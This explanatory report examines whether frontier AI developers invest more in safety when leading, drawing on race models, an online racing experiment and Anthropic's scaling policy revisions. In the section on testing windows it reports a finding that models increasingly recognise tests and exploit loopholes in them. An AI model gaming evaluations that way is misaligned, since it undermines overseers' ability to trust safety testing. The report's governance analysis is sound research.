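# Evidence linking AI developers' safety investment to their competitive position

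## The claim and how its terms are measured

An AI company's safety investment is the staff, computing power, money and time it puts into finding and reducing the harms its models could do, instead of into making them more capable. Its competitive position is how far it is ahead of or behind its rivals, either in what its models can do or in the market. Many people who work on AI governance expect companies at the frontier (the most capable models existing at a given date) to invest more in safety when they lead comfortably, and less when they trail or face a new rival.

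The reasoning behind the claim predates ChatGPT. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that careful development takes people and money that a company could use to build a less careful system sooner. The company has to curate data, test its systems, study their social effects, and sometimes delay a release or drop a project. It therefore gives up the most by being careful when being first is worth a lot, and competition gives every company more reason to hurry. A footnote about races with no finish line adds that a front-runner far ahead of the next company has less incentive to give up safety for speed. The claim is roughly that point, restated as a prediction about real companies.

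Askell and her two co-authors, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, called their argument an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. It assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, though they conceded that latecomers often do better because they can copy the leader's research and see how the market and regulators behave. Customers, courts and regulators also push companies towards safety, but Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI than elsewhere, partly because buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is. Their argument gives a reason to expect the pattern but doesn't show that it exists.

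### Three versions of the claim

The usual statement of the claim runs together three predictions that can come apart.

Under the *own-lead version* of the claim, a company does more safety work when its own lead is larger. Testing this requires comparing the same company before and after its lead changes. Under the *rank version*, leaders do more safety work than followers when companies are compared on a single date. Under the *entrant version*, incumbents cut back on safety when an entrant appears. An entrant is a company that nobody recognised as a rival until it released a competitive model.

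If a third-place company whose founders care a great deal about safety devotes a larger share of its resources to safety than any other company, the rank version fails. The own-lead version could still hold if that company does even more in the years when it is doing well. Now suppose an entrant appears with a model slightly worse than the leader's. The leader keeps its rank, but it may now expect to lose it within months and skip a round of tests. That would support the entrant version without affecting the rank version.

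The claim also needs to specify whether "more" means a larger amount or a larger share. A company that triples in size can double its safety staff and still devote a smaller share of its workforce to safety. The absolute number affects how much safety work gets done, but the claim is about how managers choose between safety and other priorities, so the share (or the effort per model) is usually the better measure.

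### The four companies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* described the company as about to sell shares to the public, which would make it also answerable to public shareholders.

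Google formed Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, in 2023 by merging its two AI laboratories. Google's other businesses fund it, so it can trail its competitors for a while without running out of money.

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. For years it released its Llama models with open weights, which anyone could download and run. It released a new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks AI models, placed Meta third among the laboratories.

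### Measures of safety investment

None of the four publishes a safety budget that an outsider could set beside the others'. Researchers have to use substitutes.

Headcount is the easiest measure to track, because safety teams have names and their leaders sometimes resign publicly. But a team's headcount falls to zero when a company dissolves it, whether the company lays off the staff or moves them into product groups, as Meta did with most of its responsible-AI team. Reassigned staff might do the same safety work there, or they might work on meeting launch deadlines. Headcount can also overstate safety investment if a company starts counting people who work on spam filters and account security as safety staff.

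The share of computing power used for safety is closer to what the claim is about, because a company has to divide the same chips between safety researchers and everyone else. Companies rarely disclose this share. Safety work is also hard to separate from commercial work. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company can classify that training as either.

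The testing window is the time testers have with a model before its release. It has the most direct connection to speed, because every extra week of testing is a week in which a rival might launch. The shorter tests at OpenAI are the best-known example. But a test may be shorter because it is more automated, or because the model differs little from a predecessor that testers already know well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognise that they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it. If so, four weeks of testing in 2026 gives less assurance than four weeks did in 2023, and even a company that kept its window constant has in effect let its standard fall.

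The number of days testers had before a launch is hard to find, because reports tend to name the testers but not how long they had. Hindustan Times, for example, lists the AI Security Institute (a British government body) and METR (a non-profit evaluator) among those who tested Claude Fable 5.2 before release, but does not give the length of their access.

A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. Its date is public, so anyone can count the days between a model's launch and its card, but the result depends on which release counts as the launch. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, then three previews, then a finished model on 17 June. A card dated 1 May would be five weeks late if the experimental version was the launch, and almost seven weeks early if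 the finished model was. The number of days also doesn't measure how thorough the tests were.

The remaining measure is written commitments, especially the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. Anyone can compare two versions of a framework line by line, but counting frameworks is less informative. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, a year in which no model stayed in front for long. That count is weak evidence against the claim, because an update can weaken a policy as easily as strengthen it. Most risk-management measures were also still voluntary, so a company could write one down and not follow it. And a few governments had begun to turn some of these practices into law, which would lead companies to publish more documents regardless of competition.

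Because these proxies are so imprecise, a change in one of them is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger when several change together at the same company within a few months of a change in its competitive position.

### Measures of position

Competitive position is easier to observe, but which company is ahead depends on the measure. Revenue affects how long a company can afford to wait, and a company that waits may lose users. Neither revenue nor user numbers are comparable across the four companies. Google and Meta can offer an assistant to people who came for search or WhatsApp, while a company that sells mainly to businesses may have few users but high revenue. Market position also doesn't always match capability. In early 2024, OpenAI lost its lead in capability, but ChatGPT remained the most widely used chatbot.

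The most convenient measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from more than 50 benchmarks. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time, so it can place models on a common scale even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model.

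Points on this scale convert roughly into time. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, so one point now represents three to four weeks of progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which puts OpenAI about seven weeks ahead.

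A lead can reasonably be called comfortable if it is longer than the delay that extra safety work would cause. Seven weeks is thin by that standard, because a company two points ahead that added two months of testing to its next model would probably lose its place to the runner-up.

The lead also disappears on some other measures. Lee found Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, and Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first on its general index in September 2026. Two months later both companies had replaced these models, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, named the successors as the top two models on the ECI.

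### Who has led since March 2023

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, far longer than any model since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that models held it for a median of about seven weeks.

"Changed hands" is a little misleading. Epoch AI counts 17 leading *models*, and many of them were OpenAI models overtaking other OpenAI models. Grouping Epoch's scores and release dates by company gives a calmer picture:

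| In front from | Company | Leading models | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | under 100 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
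| 18 November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | over 180, to June 2026 |

The lead passed from one company to another only five times from the summer of 2024 to June 2026. OpenAI led for about four-fifths of the whole period, and Meta never led.

Many of these leads were tiny, however. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, and their scores are 0.3 points apart. In June ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Epoch ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 161, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 160. Epoch refits its scores as new benchmarks come in, and its later figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. Both scores have an uncertainty range of about 158 to about 170, so it is unclear which model was better.

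The ranking is also retrospective, and it covers only models that outsiders can test. Epoch's table, for example, lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without a score. A company, however, acts on what it believes about its position, including what it knows about models it hasn't released. OpenAI lost the lead to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and regained it within weeks. It had announced o3 three months before losing the lead, so its managers may never have believed they were behind.

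The index is of little help before 2023. Epoch AI has extended its scores back to December 2021 but warns that the early ones are highly uncertain. Competitive position from 2019 to 2022 therefore has to be estimated from cruder evidence: what each company released and when, how much computing power went into it, and how long others took to match it. For GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, Epoch's table has an estimate of training compute but no score. GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much compute. Release dates also overstate the position of companies that release early. Google described a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but didn't offer the public a general chatbot until 2023, so judging Google by its products probably overstates how far behind it was in 2022.

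### How few cases there are

By Epoch's scores, a developer has held something like a comfortable lead three times since March 2023. Four months after GPT-4 came out, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored more than six points below it, a gap equal to about ten months of progress at the slower pace of those years. In December 2024, o1 scored eight points above Anthropic's best model, but five weeks later the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came within about three points of o1. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored five points above its nearest rival, and Claude Fable 5 matched that score 47 days later.

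Because OpenAI held all three leads, it would be hard to tell whether any extra safety work during those months came from leading or from the company's own habits. GPT-4's lead, the only long one, also began before any of the four developers had published a frontier safety framework, so one of the better measures of safety investment is missing for much of that lead.

The own-lead version therefore has one good case and two brief ones, at least for capability. Researchers can check the rank version on any date, but with only four companies, whose order often depends on the choice of index. The entrant version has more cases, because a newcomer can alarm the incumbents without leading the index, as DeepSeek-R1 did.

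## Race models and a laboratory race

Because there are so few real cases, some researchers have used theory and experiment to study the question. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of AI races to work out how cautious a developer can be at different distances from its rivals. Two researchers have also paid several hundred people to race each other in an online experiment.

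### How a lead pays for safety

Much of the later theory builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the model, defines this as how quickly the team could build the AI, given its talent and money, if it took no precautions. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

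Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.4, the runner-up has 1.0, and both know these numbers. If the runner-up takes no precautions, it scores 1.0. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to 0.4, the size of its lead, without falling behind. At that level, the chance of disaster is 60%. With a lead of only 0.1, it would be 90%.

This is the simplest form of the own-lead version of the claim, but the leader's safety equals its lead only if each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors call this attitude enmity and measure it from 0 to 1. Their general rule is that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

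At an enmity of 0.5, the same leader would choose a safety level of 0.8. The runner-up could then win only by cutting its own safety below 0.4, which would give it a less than 40% chance of a working AI. If it lets the leader win, the chance is 80%, but it values the leader's AI half as much as its own. Both options are worth about 0.4 to the runner-up, so it has no reason to undercut the leader. Two companies with the same lead could therefore behave quite differently if one trusts its nearest rival and the other doesn't.

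The model also implies that, with public information, an entrant matters only if it changes the gap between the top two teams. An entrant with a capability of 1.2 would halve the leader's lead and, at full enmity, halve its safety, while an entrant with 0.8 would change nothing. DeepSeek-R1 looks like the first kind, because it came much closer to OpenAI's o1 than Anthropic's best model had.

More teams also make a close race more likely. If the teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2, and enmity is at its maximum, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 42% chance of disaster with two teams, 53% with three and 67% with five. In a newer model, presented in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn similarly found that splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

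The rank version follows when each team knows only its own capability. In a two-team race at full enmity, each team then sets its safety at half its capability, so the stronger team is always the safer one. If the teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, so position can't affect safety. This ignorance also makes the race safer. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster is zero when the teams know neither capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both know both.

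### Small leads can make things worse

In that model, a slightly longer lead always leads to slightly more safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds a less simple relationship in a model where developers divide their computing power between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, so even the leader has some reason to keep putting computing power into performance.

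In one race model, one of two developers gets cheaper computing power and both respond to the change. A big enough discount brings the chance of a safe outcome close to 100%, because the other developer can no longer compete and the favoured one can spend its cheap computing power on safety. But a small discount can lower safety if more capable systems are much harder to make safe, because the favoured developer's safety work then fails to keep up with its performance.

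If this is right, the own-lead version might hold only for large leads. Most leads since March 2023 have been a few index points at most, and the model gives little reason to expect companies that were barely ahead to do extra safety work.

Jensen and colleagues also found that developers in a close race both stay careful if extra capability doesn't make a system harder to make safe. They give the example of self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. Developers cut corners when extra capability does make safety harder to achieve, and Jensen and colleagues thought this conflict was probably the more common case.

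### When competition raises safety spending

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied a market in which safety and competitiveness don't conflict. One company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model sometimes makes mistakes that cost the agency money, like giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, which makes these mistakes rarer.

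Competition affects an agency's safety spending in two ways here. It lowers the agency's sales and profits, so the agency gains less from preventing accidents. But having fewer accidents also lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take customers from its rivals, especially when their services are similar.

Tsoy's formula for how strongly an agency's profit depends on its costs makes it possible to compare the two effects. With two agencies, the benefit of cutting accident costs falls by about 16% as their services go from completely different to two-thirds interchangeable. It then rises by about 5% as the services become nearly identical. Adding agencies reduces what each would want to spend but gives the provider a reason to spend more, because one round of safety training helps every customer. As the number of agencies grows, total investment falls at first and then rises once there are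 many.

The models reach opposite results because they make different assumptions about how safety affects a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. In Tsoy's model, safety training doesn't make the AI less useful, and it saves money for the company that pays for it, so a safer company is a stronger competitor. The harm also falls mostly on the business that caused it. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where most of the harm would fall on other people.

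Frontier developers do both kinds of safety work. Customers notice when a chatbot gives bad advice, so competition could well push a company to fix that. They are much less likely to notice if the company spent an extra month testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that month delays the launch. Competition could therefore lead a company to spend more on reliability and less on tests for rare disasters, and the change would not show in its total safety budget.

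Tsoy's model is weaker evidence on competition between frontier developers, because the competing firms in it are the developers' customers. An appendix briefly considers a second AI provider or a possible entrant. Either one gives the agencies a better alternative, so the original provider has to charge less, but its safety investment stays roughly the same. That would count against the entrant version. However, people expect an entrant to matter mainly because developers hurry to release, and the provider in this model doesn't. All the agencies also start with the same costs, so the model has no leader or follower to compare.

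### Leaders who pause and followers who don't

Firms can also improve safety by slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed, from a complete pause to a full race, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances separately at a constant rate. Once the more capable firm's AI advances beyond what that research can make safe, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their future profits.

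One stable outcome of this game closely resembles the rank version of the claim. The follower always races, while the leader goes some distance past the safe level and then pauses until either the safety research or the follower catches up. Both firms want the same things and behave differently only because of their positions in the race.

But this happens only if the risk of disaster is high enough. Suppose that racing side by side would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, while slowing to the pace of safety research, which is half their top speed, would raise them by 5%. If the yearly risk of disaster from racing is constant and below about 5%, the two firms earn more by racing together than by slowing down together. When the risk is low enough, racing is the only stable outcome, and a lead doesn't make either firm more careful.

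At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pausing are both stable outcomes. One pair of firms could therefore race while an identical pair in the same position pauses, because the firms in each pair expect different behavior from their rivals. In the cautious outcome, even tied firms both pause, as long as they aren't too far beyond the safe level.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing rivals' capabilities. They found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that breaks the pause can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results seem to differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and react, so they can also use what they learn to punish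 a rival that speeds up. Real companies can react too, but only to what they can observe.

### A race between paid strangers

All of these models assume that people work out their interests and act on them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. Their game is based on a model from *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and other colleagues. In that model, unsafe developers move faster but bear the risk of their choice, and safe developers pay an extra cost.

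The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race should last nine rounds. Participants could see both players' previous moves, progress and accumulated risk.

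Unsafe also paid more in every round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the prize of 100 units (worth £2), which went to whoever was ahead at the end or was split if the players tied.

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

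One Unsafe choice is enough to beat an opponent who always plays Safe. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. After allowing for the risk of a setback, that player's expected earnings are about 103 units in the 60% version and about 99 in the 90% version.

### The tests they planned in advance

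Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, publicly recording them before collecting the data. They expected participants to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict how often they played Unsafe. To measure this willingness, they asked each participant to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

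The results supported neither hypothesis. From the second round onwards, participants played Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions, and their choice of gamble didn't significantly predict their moves. The size of the risk may have mattered so little because a player could win while taking little risk.

The researchers added the 10% version later, after seeing that participants weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Unsafe play was more common there, at 64%. The difference is statistically significant when comparing participants' averages, but not in the main regressions, which account for factors such as the previous round's moves. The researchers also ran the three versions in different months, and South Africans made up 69% of the participants in the 10% version but only 23% in the 60% version. The regressions control for nationality, but the groups may have differed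 in other ways.

### What happened when players were ahead

The result in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers chose after their planned tests had failed. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to estimate how the chance of playing Unsafe depended on both players' previous moves and on how far ahead or behind the participant was.

In the fullest specification, each step of lead had a coefficient of -0.296. At that value, a participant who would play Unsafe half the time when level with the opponent would play it about 43% of the time when one step ahead and about 57% when one step behind. The effect is noticeable, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true figure for a one-step lead could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to just under 50%.

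The p-value was 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. When the researchers left out whether the participant had played Unsafe in the first round, the coefficient shrank to -0.238 and the p-value rose to 0.113. Because this exploratory result passes the threshold in one reasonable specification and misses it in another, it is weak evidence by itself, but a good reason to run a new experiment.

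The coefficient of -0.296 also applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. The regression includes interaction terms, which allow the effect of a lead to change with what just happened. The one for the participant's own Unsafe move was +0.466 (p = 0.011). Adding it to -0.296 gives +0.170, so after playing Unsafe, participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to do it again. The same calculation for every combination of previous moves gives:

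| Previous round | Coefficient per step ahead | Chance of Unsafe one step ahead | Chance of Unsafe one step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | -0.296 | 43% | 57% |
| Only the opponent played Unsafe | -0.078 | 48% | 52% |
| Only the participant played Unsafe | +0.170 | 54% | 46% |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% | 45% |

*All percentages start from a 50% chance when the players are level.*

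Participants played Unsafe 58% of the time overall, so the situation in the top row wasn't the usual one. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a single effect of position across all situations, it was slightly positive (+0.106, or +0.065 with the first-round choice included), but neither figure was significant at the 5% level. They report that participants who were behind played Unsafe more often in the raw data, but "being ahead makes people safer" oversimplifies their regressions.

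The effect of position is hard to estimate partly because players created their own leads. Unsafe is worth half a step more than Safe, so a player who is one step ahead must have played Unsafe exactly two more times than the opponent. People who like playing Unsafe therefore tend to be ahead, and they probably go on playing Unsafe. This would hide some of the caution that a lead might produce, so the real effect of position could be stronger than estimated.

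Winners played Unsafe more often than losers because of the same arithmetic. Both players in a race play the same number of rounds, so under the rules the one with more Unsafe moves always finishes in front. The difference therefore doesn't show whether being ahead made the winners more or less careful, and it isn't evidence against the claim.

It is also unclear why the players who were behind took more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that they were afraid of falling behind. But only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could play Unsafe without expecting a setback and earn an extra 1.4 units each round. A leader who played Unsafe risked a likely prize. Some trailing players may have chosen Unsafe simply because they understood these rules well. A trailing AI company is in a different position, because its model can cause harm even if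 the company never takes the lead.

### Copying the opponent

The opponent's last move predicted whether a participant would play Unsafe better than position did. If a participant had a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after a round in which both players chose Safe, that chance would be about 65% had the opponent alone played Unsafe (p = 0.002). A one-step lead made a smaller difference.

But the size of this effect depends on the method. The researchers had also preregistered a model that allows some pairs to be more aggressive than others throughout the race. In that model, the same change raises the chance of Unsafe only to about 57%, and the result is just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their coefficients describe associations and don't isolate the effect of a single move.

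They then compared four simple strategies: always playing Safe, always playing Unsafe, and copying the opponent after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only stable strategy was to start with Safe and then copy. A player who does this against an opponent who always plays Unsafe stays half a step behind for the whole race, which is an advantage because the loser can't suffer a setback. At 10% and 60%, the stable strategies both began with Unsafe. Always playing Safe was never stable, because an opponent could win with a single Unsafe move.

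If companies behave like this, a developer's safety effort might depend more on what its rivals do than on how far ahead it is. A leader could cut its testing because a distant competitor had released a barely tested model, and two evenly matched companies could both stay careful for a long time if neither cut back first. The claim about competitive position would not account for either case.

### Earlier contest experiments

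Other experiments give some support to the idea that people take more risks when they are losing. In their review of research on tournaments, Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants often take bigger risks when they have little chance of winning, when risk-taking improves their relative performance, or when the winner gets most of the reward. A losing player has reason to gamble because a bad result changes little and a good one might win the prize. According to the same review, the effect varies with the rules of the contest, participants' gender, their current standing and whether they won or lost earlier rounds.

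In some of the economic models of patent races that Fudenberg and Koh discuss, a competitor that falls behind loses its motivation to keep up, which is called a discouragement effect. If AI developers respond the same way, a company just behind the leader might rush, while one that is years behind might give up on the frontier or look for a different market. The rank version of the claim groups both companies together as followers.

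These experiments are only loosely related to AI safety. In most tournaments, a risky choice makes the result more variable, whereas a company that skips a test releases its model sooner and may never find out what the test would have caught. Fernández Domingos and Han found few earlier studies of repeated races in which risky choices both speed up progress and build up danger. The main exception they name is Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment.

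### From participants to companies

An experiment with people recruited online can show whether a particular set of incentives is enough to change behaviour. The participants had no investors or national rivalry to worry about and were competing with a stranger for £2, yet many chose the faster, riskier option most of the time. That makes it more believable that competition could have a similar effect on people with far more to gain, but the experiment can't show how large that effect would be.

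The experiment is much less informative about the entrant version because every participant faced exactly one opponent throughout. No third player joined partway through. Nobody raced alone either, so the experiment cannot measure how much of the Unsafe play came from having a rival.

Unlike a lone participant, a company also has researchers, lawyers and managers who may disagree about a release, and staff who can quit or complain in public. It has a reputation to protect and may expect to release many more models. These pressures could make a company more cautious than a participant who will never meet the opponent again. On the other hand, participants risked only their own earnings, while a company that releases a dangerous model also puts other people at risk and may not pay for most of the damage.

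A better experiment could fix at least the problem of players creating their own leads. Researchers could give a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start, vary its size, and add a third player to some races. Any difference in Unsafe play between players with and without a head start would then come from the lead itself. Researchers can't randomly assign leads to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose positions may partly result from their own safety decisions.

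## Safety policies that make commitments depend on competitors

Several frontier safety frameworks contain safety commitments that are more or less binding depending on what rival developers do or how far ahead the company is. Anthropic has published the most detailed ones, and successive versions of its policy show how its position changed.

### An exception for emergencies

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any other company had one. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

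Anthropic's policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency". The company said it could imagine loosening its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. It would first consult governments, and it would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have come close to meeting this description.

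In a footnote, Anthropic said it would let a model drop to a lower safety level if, for example, defenses against biological attacks improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it would not count other companies' language models as a reason to lower the level, even if those models posed a catastrophic risk, because doing so could start a race to the bottom.

The second version kept the main promise, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. But the exception became much broader. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that a new footnote said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception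 no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor or a catastrophe to be imminent. In return, Anthropic said it would invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, call this an escape clause and conclude that it made all the commitments conditional in principle. Many readers still thought the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

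### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's plans, which apply whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans include keeping safeguards at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections, which make it harder to steal a model or use it to make chemical or biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became an industry recommendation, which Anthropic won't promise to follow alone.

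Anthropic mainly argues that safety is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so one company that pauses may not make the world safer. If the others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore changed its policy because of competition it expected, not because it had already lost its position by pausing.

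An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, identifies the executive as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

In a blog post that Williams and Freund summarize, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. He also stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken, argued that the highest security standards weren't yet possible, and said that sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

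Another reason for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deceive itself about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This incentive would exist even without rivals, although a pause hurts the company more when rivals keep going.

### When a lead requires a delay

Anthropic lists its competitor-contingent commitments in an appendix. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, they cover three situations:

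| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes its lead is significant |
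| Competitors have strong safeguards | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

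"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. Anthropic's models would meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress became twice as fast and automated research was plausibly a large part of the reason. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress wouldn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help.

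Shortly before introducing the appendix in February, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach even the lower research threshold in the old policy, roughly the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. Neither promise to delay would have applied to that model.

Anthropic's policy includes a safety commitment that depends on the company's own lead. Anthropic promises extra care while it is well ahead, but is no longer bound by that promise when its rivals catch up. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model behaves similarly.

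Anthropic would rarely be able to tell that it has such a lead. It needs clear evidence that nobody else will "soon" have a comparable model, but it doesn't define "soon", and its rivals don't reveal everything they are building. If leads stay as short as most have been since early 2024, this commitment may require a delay of only a few weeks, or none at all.

Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is also easy to escape, because it applies only if every competitor near the threshold has strong safeguards. If four companies had excellent safeguards and a fifth had poor ones, Anthropic would no longer have to keep its promise to delay.

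Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, although Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts high danger when rivals are close. The company can instead argue that its AI models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already create, which is close to the reasoning it rejected in 2023.

If Anthropic relies on this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. These rules make the reasoning easier to criticize, but they don't stop Anthropic from going ahead.

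The effect of uncertainty has changed too. Under the 2024 policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and add safeguards. In the new appendix, Anthropic says that it will often lack enough information about its competitors and will have to use its judgment. Not knowing enough about a competitor's model can now mean that Anthropic has no duty to delay.

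Anthropic can still be more careful than the appendix requires. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that in November 2026 the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### GovAI's objections and partial defense

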